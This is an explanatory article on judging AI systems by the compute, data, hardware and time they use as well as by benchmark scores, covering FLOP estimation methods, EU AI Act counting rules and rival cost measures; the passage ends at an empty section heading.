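# Comparing AI systems by compute, data and time as well as by benchmark score

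## What a benchmark score leaves out

Resource-adjusted comparison means judging AI systems by both what they achieve and the computation, data, chips, money and time they use to achieve it. People more often compare systems by benchmark score alone. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, and a system's score is its result on that set, usually the percentage it solves. Scores are easy to rank, and developers tend to announce new models with tables of them.

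*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes a table comparing the benchmark scores of a language model from the Allen Institute for AI with those of Qwen 3, a Chinese model of the same size. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the Olmo model scored 96.2% and Qwen 3 scored 95.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Olmo model scored 57.5% and Qwen 3 scored 67.3%. The table has no column for resources, but the paper adds that the Olmo model learned from roughly one sixth as much text. Someone who only wants good answers to science questions can ignore that difference, but it matters to anyone judging which team has the better training method.

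Benchmarks have other faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, describes models whose training data included the test questions, and systems that do well in controlled tests but worse in ordinary use. These faults affect whether a score measures the right thing, but leaving out compute, data and time would matter even if the benchmark were flawless.

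### Training and running a language model

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible continuation. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, which are called parameters or weights. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion of them. The model handles text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word.

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually come next more probable. The loss measures the model's prediction error. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss for that token.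 The overall loss is the average across all tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a token loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0, and a probability of 1 gives 0, so lower is better. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss.

Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts text well but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on worked examples, then reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Running the trained model is called inference. The model produces an answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through its parameters. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they produce many more tokens per question. Their scores therefore depend partly on how much compute a tester or user lets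 them use after training.

Compute is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on the 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage would take about 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

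A training run can also be measured in chips, days and dollars. The main pretraining stage of Olmo 3 took 9.5 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and then 35 days on 1,024. With two shorter stages, pretraining took about 47 days, and post-training took nine more. At $2 per chip-hour, 56 days on 1,024 chips cost $2.75 million. Ettinger and colleagues prefer elapsed days to the customary dollar figure, and they note that the 56 days mostly reflect applying a finished recipe, without the research that could have made the timeline much longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading developers pretrain for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

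Even within one project, a stage's share of the total can depend on the unit used. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, reports totals of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, about 250,000 chip-hours and €500,000. Post-training used about 4,000 of those chip-hours, or 1.6%, but only about 0.6% of the FLOP, because the chips ran at well below a tenth of their theoretical speed during that stage.

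### The scaling law, and why loss is not enough

More training compute lowers the loss in a fairly regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that regularity, and in its simplest form it reads:

L = E + k · C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is a floor below which more compute cannot reduce the loss. Researchers estimate E, k and a from experiments. If a were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase would remove about 11% of what remained. Each such step multiplies compute by the same factor, so charts put compute on a logarithmic axis, where 1, 10 and 100 are equally spaced.

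Other versions of the law replace C with model size and the number of training tokens. Fitting them takes many training runs, because a single large run supplies very few data points. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) uses more than 450 runs to trace how loss varies with model size and with the amount of data in each of two successive training stages.

Loss is a possible alternative to benchmark scores. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a measure that all developers could share, and published figures for the base models of OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used those figures to calculate that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

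But loss covers only pretraining. According to the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Losses are also hard to compare between developers, according to the post, because developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Ivanov measured the gap between loss and score for open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with equal base-model loss, a combined benchmark index still rose over time, about half as fast as it did for the best open-weight reasoning models overall.

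OpenAI's chart also shares the main defect of a benchmark table. Its horizontal axis shows dates, and Raschka wished it showed training FLOP instead. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much came from better methods.

### One score is one point on a curve

A tester can plot a system's score curve, which shows its score as a function of the resource spent, by running the system at several budgets and recording the score at each. A published benchmark score is one point on that curve. Here are invented curves for three systems.

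| Budget (units) | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 45% | 40% | 38% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| 30 | 52% | 70% | 58% |

The unit can be dollars, hours, tokens or operations. If it measures inference compute, each column describes one model given more and more compute. If it measures training compute, every cell requires training a separate model, which makes the curve much more expensive to produce.

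A fixed-budget comparison gives each system the same amount of a resource and compares their scores. A beats B by 15 points when each has 1 unit, but B beats A by 10 points when each has 10. Both results are correct, and a buyer needs the one that matches their own budget. Scores can mislead when the budgets differ and nobody reports it. If A's developer tests with 10 units and B's developer with 3, A scores 50% and B scores 40%, so A appears stronger, although B would beat it by 10 points with the same 10 units. A single score is less misleading once a system's curve has flattened. A gains only two points between 10 and 30 units, so a test at either budget describes it about equally well.

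A fixed-target comparison measures the resources each system needs to reach the same score. To reach 40%, A needs 1 unit and B needs 3, so A is three times as efficient. To reach 50%, A needs 10 units and B needs between 3 and 10, so B is now more efficient. A does not reach 60% at any resource level in the table, so the tester cannot report a ratio for that score. A claim that one system is "three times as efficient" as another therefore applies to a particular score and may fail a few points higher.

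Score and resource use together define the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no rival beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. When a system can run at several budgets, each budget counts as a separate entry. In the table, the frontier consists of A at 1 and 3 units and B at 10 and 30. A at 10 units is excluded because B scores higher at that budget. C is not on the frontier at any budget, but it never trails the best system by more than 12 points, whereas A trails by 18 at one end of the table and B by 15 at the other. Someone who had to choose a system before knowing the budget could reasonably choose C.

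### The demand to report resources

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, proposed to judge advances in AI by whether they push this frontier outward. They listed eight resources that an AI system may use: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human effort, computation, network facilities and time. A single user with settled preferences could combine all of these into one number, the benefit of the system's performance minus the burden of the resources it uses. But a large company may welcome a modest speed-up that requires far more computation, while a lone researcher has no use for it, and a frontier lets each of them choose the point that suits them. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues would also give credit to a method slightly below the frontier if it is unusually flexible, as C is, or if it works very differently from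 the dominant approach and might overtake it later.

They warn that a straight line between two points on the frontier may not show what a user can achieve by combining the systems. For example, A uses 3 units and B uses 10. If the units are inference compute per task, a user can send half the tasks to each system and score 52.5% with an average of 6.5 units per task. If the units are training compute, using both systems takes 13 units and gives a lower score than using B alone, which takes 10.

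The case studies by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues show how little of this can be reconstructed from published work. One compares DeepMind's game-playing programs on playing strength, computation and reliance on human players. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero formed the frontier on these three axes. AlphaGo Fan was not on it because AlphaGo Zero played better, used less computation and did not learn from human games. AlphaZero was not on the frontier either, but they still call it a breakthrough because it mastered chess and shogi as well as Go, and none of the axes measured generality. Even this rough comparison required a conversion rate between types of chip. By their count, none of the papers on these programs accounted for hardware, nor did any of the papers behind 20 entries for systems that play Atari video games.

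A year later Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, argued from money, emissions and access. The computation behind the largest training runs had grown an estimated 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they feared that students and academics could no longer take part. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, between 75% and 90% of the papers at each conference aimed mainly at accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues wrote the cost of a result R as a product:

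Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training set, and H is the number of experiments that developers run to settle the design. A benchmark table gives especially little information about H. One Google project trained over 12,800 networks in its search for a good design. More computation can also bring only a small improvement. Between two well-known image-recognition models, ResNet and ResNeXt, an increase of almost 35% in operations per image raised accuracy by half a percentage point.

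Schwartz and colleagues did not want to end expensive research, but they asked for efficiency to be a criterion alongside accuracy, for every result to include a count of operations, and for a curve of accuracy against budget. The method for that curve came from *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), which estimated the best score a team can expect from a given budget for experiments. Dodge and colleagues used it to compare approaches at a set budget and to estimate the budget needed to match a score that someone else had reported. The best approach changed with the budget, and the estimates of the budget needed varied drastically. In the same year, François Chollet went further and defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

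Much of the later work addressed environmental impact. *Green AI* (2025), a systematic review with the same main title, finds that researchers still base the term on the definition by Schwartz and colleagues, and the definitions it collects mostly emphasize energy and carbon.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, renewed the call for curves in 2026. Schwartz and colleagues worried that researchers use too much compute, whereas AISI worries that testers use too little. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI describes a model's capability as "not a single score but a curve" over inference compute, and asks evaluators to publish the curve, especially where performance may still be rising. A score from a rising curve is only a lower bound. A tester who stopped at 3 units of compute would score system B at 40% and wouldn't know that it reaches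 70% with ten times as much.

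## How training compute is counted

Plotting benchmark scores against training compute requires a compute figure for each system. Developers seldom publish one, and those who do rarely explain how they calculated it. Analysts estimate it either from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on, or from the chips used and the length of the training run. With good inputs, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. Choices about which computation to include in the total cause larger differences.

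### Counting from the model and its data

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers. To process a token, the model multiplies each of these parameters by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass, and it ends in a prediction. In training, a backward pass follows, in which the algorithm works back from the prediction error to find how each parameter should change. At every layer it calculates how the loss depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can repeat the procedure one layer earlier. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter. Two plus four gives the 6 in the standard formula:

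C ≈ 6 · N · D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, with a token counted again each time the model rereads it. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This derivation follows *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. The formula omits the step that updates the parameters, because developers take it only once per large batch of text. It also omits part of the cost of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the text. That cost grows with the length of the text. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the formula with a detailed calculation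 for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from the detailed calculation. Most of that model's training texts were about 8,000 tokens long. For a model trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more, analysts would need the detailed calculation.

In small models, the formula can overestimate compute instead. The first Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, had 213 million parameters and was trained on about 7.5 billion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the layer-by-layer count in Epoch AI's *Estimation* is 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from 62 million parameters in tables that convert words into numbers. The formula counts these parameters, but looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. Such tables make little difference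 in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Some measuring software counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, since a chip can perform both in a single instruction. Chip manufacturers usually count them as two, so anyone who mixes the conventions will be off by a factor of two.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, meaning those that a given token passes through. For example, training a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any one token, on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total instead would give 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twenty times too high. The total still determines how much memory the model needs, because the chips must store every expert, so a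 useful description of the model gives both parameter counts.

### Counting from the chips and the time

The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the highest number of operations per second on the manufacturer's datasheet, and utilisation is the share of it that the training run achieves. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model trained for 18 days, or 1,555,200 seconds, on 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation the run comes to:

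10⁴ × 1,555,200 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The two results match because the invented figures describe the same run. In practice, an outsider often knows which chips were used and for how many days, but has to guess the utilisation. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory, for other chips on the network, or for an earlier step to finish. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. In the example, guessing 30% gives 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guessing 50% gives 7.8 × 10²⁴, so the estimate moves by a quarter in either direction.

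A mistake about peak speed distorts the estimate more. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the peak speed, so a datasheet lists several speeds for the same chip. An analyst who uses the 8-bit speed for a run that used 16-bit arithmetic doubles the estimate to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are among the most capable, so this error would put the estimate above a legal threshold.

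Datasheets also quote speeds that assume sparsity, meaning that half the numbers in each small block are zero and the chip can skip them. These speeds are typically twice the ordinary ones, and Epoch AI warns that they are relevant only to running a model, not training it. Someone who makes both mistakes overestimates compute fourfold. An estimate can be just as uncertain even when the chips and training time are fully known. MedBERT's developers trained it for one week on a single chip but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster matrix units. Epoch AI estimates that these two unknowns could change the result by a factor of four.

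### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to apply both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), although in the annex they recommend the harmonic mean. The choice hardly matters when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, because the geometric mean is then 1.18 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.17 times.

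The two methods are often not independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying tokens per second by operations per token and dividing by the chips' peak speed, so a hardware estimate that uses their figure repeats the operation count. The same arithmetic can recover an unreported utilisation. At full 16-bit speed, the chips in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage could have performed about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the time that stage took. The formula gives 1.06 × 10²⁴, so the chips averaged about 30% of their peak speed, including any idle time.

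A large disagreement between two estimates of the same model's training compute can show that an assumption is wrong. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should count compute under the AI Act, include estimates for eight small models. For one of them, a language model with a billion parameters, the Commission multiplied 370,000 chip-hours by the H100's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 50% to get 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the 6·N·D formula, the model would have had to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute. None of the other language models in the list processed more than 36 trillion. Either the chips ran far below half their peak speed, or the hours included work other than training passes through this model.

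Epoch AI prefers the operation count when it has the inputs, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulators. Developers guard chip counts and running times less closely than a model's design and data, and cloud providers could help to verify them. The method also covers any training technique, as long as the computation runs on the developer's own chips. But it cannot distinguish between kinds of computation on the same chip, which is a drawback when the rules count only some kinds.

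### Why a FLOP varies with the hardware

A total in FLOP counts a 32-bit multiplication and an 8-bit one equally. Epoch AI and the European Commission both count operations this way at every precision. The simplification is fairly safe for judging what training achieves with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, because according to Erben and colleagues, a model that uses 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better for the same number of operations. Precision makes a large difference to cost, however, because the same number of operations takes roughly half as much chip time in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic.

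Counting all operations equally is harder to defend in extreme cases such as BitNet, an experimental design that stores each weight in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model. They get that figure by dividing 6 by about 38, the factor by which the design reduces energy use. The result therefore measures electricity rather than operations, and combining it with ordinary counts would mix two different units.

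Useful speed also depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to its processors, so FLOP alone don't determine it. If two chips have the same peak speed but one spends time waiting for data, the one that delivers data faster will finish sooner. Some newer designs keep fast memory on the chip itself, and others build their circuits around larger units of work than the usual multiplication of two matrices. Their datasheet speeds are hard to compare with those of conventional chips, and a utilisation figure from one design is a poor estimate for another. Calculating the number of operations from N and D avoids this problem but doesn't show how long the run will take.

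Chips can also perform operations that the formula omits. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If they recalculate all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The European Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work because it doesn't improve the model.

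### Which computation belongs in the total

Even with perfect records, two analysts can report very different compute totals for the same model, depending on whether they include compute used outside the final training run. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). But GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, counting experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which covers both experiments and final runs, was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

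The usual counts omit experiments and failed runs. Erben and colleagues regard these as contributions to the field in general, much like the lessons of earlier papers, and the European Commission exempts compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". Omitting them is reasonable when describing a single model, since one experiment may inform many later ones. It works less well when comparing two research teams, because the total leaves out the number of experiments (H in the *Green AI* cost formula). A team that found its recipe after ten attempts gets the same total as a team that needed a thousand.

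The conventions differ on other items. Epoch AI counts pretraining and post-training but not supporting work. Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The European Commission's principle is broader. It says developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions.

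| Computation | Epoch AI | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and failed runs | No | No | No |
| Post-training of the final model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | No | No, if other models could reuse the data | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No | No | No |
| Running the teacher | No | Yes | Yes, by the general principle |
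| Training a separate reward model | No | No, if it stays fixed | No |

The European Commission's column applies to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For models below it, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A model can therefore have two official totals, and the lower one determines whether it passes 10²³ FLOP, the guidelines' approximate threshold for a general-purpose model.

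#### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Post-training used to take so little compute that it could be ignored. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on worked examples took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The proportion is higher for reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero as for pretraining its base model. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and expected that it could soon make up most of the total.

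In reinforcement learning, too, the number of training tokens is a poor guide to the number of operations. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Writing each token takes two operations per parameter, whether or not the developer later trains on the attempt. In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it, by Erben and colleagues' figures. An analyst who counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues include the search because the positions it produced depended on the network's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different network.

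The hardware method covers all of this work, but only if the analyst uses a separate utilisation figure for each stage. EngGPT2's chips ran at less than a tenth of their theoretical speed in post-training, so assuming a typical 40% utilisation would have overstated that stage's compute at least fourfold.

Training steps that use little compute can have large effects on scores. For Tülu 3 405B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, a round of training on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 1/80,000 of the model's total. This round raised the average benchmark result from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. Skipping it hardly affects the FLOP figure, but can hide the step that explains a difference in scores.

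#### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training text written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Under the European Commission's rule, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. If the samples are equally long and the generating model is as large as the new one, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, while training on that token once takes six. Most of the computation for heavily filtered data can therefore happen before training starts, and an outside analyst who knows only N and D cannot see it.

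Generating the data for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% of its pretraining compute budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI calls the case relatively extreme. The text came from GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model. A log of Microsoft's training chips would not have included computation on OpenAI's machines.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They compare such data to text by human writers, and they doubt that anyone could audit a dataset to find out which model wrote which part. They concede that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The European Commission exempts only public synthetic datasets, because a developer may be unable to tell them from other public text. Under this exemption, two developers can train the same model on the same synthetic text and report different totals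 if one generated the text privately and the other downloaded it.

#### Teachers in distillation

In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher's predictions. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. That figure is the right one if the teacher already exists, but anyone starting from nothing would also have to count the compute for training the teacher.

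Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example had a teacher with 400 billion parameters, all of them active. The student's own training still takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the teacher makes one forward pass over each of the 15 trillion tokens, that adds 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the compute of the student's training. The sum is then 1.8 × 10²⁵. If the teacher was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training adds 3.6 × 10²⁵, for a total of 5.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's convention counts only the student's training, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would report 1.8 × 10²⁵, and so, apparently, would the European Commission, whose exemption mentions the teacher's training but not its forward passes.

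It is reasonable to leave out the teacher's training because one teacher can serve many students, and adding its full training compute to each student's total would count the same operations repeatedly. But the omission makes distilled models look more efficient than models that learned without a teacher, so a fair comparison of training methods should at least state whether a teacher was involved.

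Counting rules differ for models that developers assemble from older ones. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, as the experts in a single mixture-of-experts model, the European Commission counts the training behind all the weights, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute used to train the largest component, 10²⁵ FLOP, because they doubt that joining the models adds much capability. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

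### How firm the official rules are

The guidelines are not legally binding, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. A July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), still gives the 10²³ criterion as current. As of April, the Commission had not committed to updating the higher threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

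Compute counts also determine who is responsible for a modified model. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning requires.

Developers may use either method, as long as they judge their estimate to be accurate within 30% and document their assumptions. In the worked example, any utilisation from 30% to 50% gives an estimate within 30% of the one at 40%. Using the wrong number format or making a different decision about the teacher changes the estimate by more than that.

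### Estimates for models whose makers disclose nothing

Outsiders rarely have the information needed to estimate training compute to within 30%. OpenAI disclosed that training ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP from this figure by assuming 30% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, the latter because a large company had trained the model. When a developer does not name the chip, Epoch AI may infer it from the company and the year.

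If there is too little information about both the model and the hardware, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the score of the model in question. The method assumes that this model is about as efficient as the models used to fit the curve. A developer with an unusually good training method would therefore appear to have used more compute than it did.

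Epoch AI gives each of its training compute estimates one of three confidence labels, which correspond to 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is labeled "Speculative" because it depends on second-hand reports about the model's chips and training time. A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP has an interval from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly a thousandfold range.

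Two models can be ranked in the wrong order even when both estimates have the best label, "Confident". Suppose the estimates are 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and both have errors as wide as the "Confident" band allows. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 23% chance that the first model used more compute. Such uncertainty also affects counts of models above a threshold. In mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

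Compute estimates based on benchmark scores need separate treatment in comparisons of efficiency. If an analyst infers a model's compute from its scores and then plots those scores against the inferred compute, the model will land near the curve used for the inference, however much compute its developer used. Epoch AI therefore marks such estimates in its database and advises users to exclude them when analyzing how scores depend on compute.

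## Parameters, operations and seconds as rival measures of cost

Even an exact FLOP count is only one measure of the resources a model uses. Researchers also compare models by speed and by number of parameters, which largely determines how much memory a model needs. These measures usually rise and fall together among models of one design, but they can rank models of different designs in opposite orders. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, at a time when papers on language models mostly reported parameters and papers on image recognition mostly reported FLOP.

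Speed can mean throughput, the number of examples or tokens a system processes per second, or latency, the time it takes to return a result. A system that processes a batch of 100 images in one second has a throughput of 100 images per second, but its latency is one second. Latency matters to someone waiting for an answer, while throughput matters to a company with a million documents to process.

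### How the measures come apart

Suppose a standard Transformer has six layers with 10 million parameters each. A Universal Transformer applies a single layer six times. A Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, sends each token through one expert in each layer. The three designs compare as follows, assuming two operations per parameter used.

| Design | Parameters | Operations per token |
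|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer, six layers | 60 million | 120 million |
| Universal Transformer, one layer applied six times | 10 million | 120 million |
| Switch Transformer, six layers with eight experts each | 480 million | 120 million |

Dehghani and colleagues compared real models of all three designs on 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips. When they plotted quality against the number of parameters, the Universal Transformer was close to the frontier, and the Switch Transformer did worse than a standard model of the same size. When they plotted quality against FLOP, the Switch Transformer offered an excellent trade-off, as it also did on speed, and the Universal Transformer looked wasteful. In the invented example, this is because a Universal Transformer needs a layer six times as large to have 60 million parameters, and applying that layer six times takes 720 million operations per token.

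A low operation count does not guarantee speed. Sparse models can need far fewer operations than dense ones, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, without a matching gain in speed, because the chips also spend time routing tokens to experts and fetching weights from memory. Splitting a large weight matrix into several small ones can remove 75% of a network's operations and still make it slower, because standard GPU software handles one large multiplication more efficiently than several small ones.

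Differences in depth can also make parameter and operation counts rank models differently from running time. The layers of a network must run one after another, whereas a chip can perform many of the multiplications within a wide layer at the same time. Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer image model with a wider, shallower one that had about as many parameters and needed about as many operations. The deep model was clearly the better choice when judged by parameters or operations, but not when judged by milliseconds per image, because more of its work had to happen in sequence.

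The number of parameters can be almost useless as a measure of computation. Some image models cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. With patches 8 pixels wide, one such model had 86.5 million parameters and took 78.5 billion operations and 7.17 milliseconds to process an image. With patches 64 pixels wide, it had 10% more parameters (95.3 million) but took only 0.93 billion operations and 0.11 milliseconds, which made it 65 times as fast.

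Designers can also optimise a model for one measure of cost. The developers of EfficientNet, a family of image models, searched for designs that needed few operations. In the comparison by Dehghani and colleagues, EfficientNets were on the frontier for both parameters and FLOP, but Swin Transformers, a rival family, led on throughput.

### When matching costs cripples the baseline

Researchers often try to make a comparison fair by giving both models the same number of parameters or the same compute. Matching parameters fails when the parameters require different amounts of computation. For example, the language model ByT5 reads individual bytes instead of tokens, so it doesn't need a large vocabulary table. Its developers replaced the missing parameters by enlarging the rest of the network. Dropping the table saved almost no arithmetic, but enlarging the network added a great deal, so ByT5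 was much slower than other models with the same number of parameters.

Matching compute can also be unfair if it requires shrinking the baseline too much. Perceiver IO saves computation by compressing its input into a shorter sequence, without reducing its number of parameters. To compare it with BERT, an older language model, at equal FLOP, its developers shrank BERT to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Dehghani and colleagues objected that a BERT this small lacked the capacity to do well. They also argued that it would have been substantially faster than Perceiver IO, so a comparison at equal speed would have allowed a larger BERT.

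A user can still learn from the Perceiver IO result which of those two models does better for that number of operations. But the result is weak evidence that the new design is better than BERT's, because a designer with the same budget might not have built such a shallow BERT. Dehghani and colleagues recommend matching models in more than one way and plotting quality against every available cost measure. They also ask researchers to limit efficiency claims to the setup tested.

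### What wall-clock time adds

Wall-clock time is the time that passes between the start and end of a run. Rearranging the hardware formula for training compute shows how it relates to FLOP:

seconds = C / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

A FLOP count gives only C, but running time also depends on utilisation. Utilisation depends on how much of the work can run in parallel, how much data the chips must move, and how efficient the software is. Suppose a new method needs 20% fewer operations but lowers utilisation from 40% to 30%. The run then takes 0.8 / 0.75 = 1.07 times as long, even though it uses fewer operations.

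Time measures the combined effect of the method, the chips and the programming. NVIDIA achieved a 2.7-fold speedup in one set of tests with better software on the same hardware, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. A researcher who timed a new model on the new software and an old model on the old software could mistake such a gain for a better design.

Times are comparable only on fixed hardware, and even machines with the same chips can differ in speed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model on eight H100 chips, the record in May 2026 was about 81.8 seconds. One contestant measured the existing code at 85.9 seconds on eight rented H100s (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). The contestant's improvement lowered the official record by 0.6 seconds, about a seventh of the difference between the two machines.

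### Three contests that score time to a target

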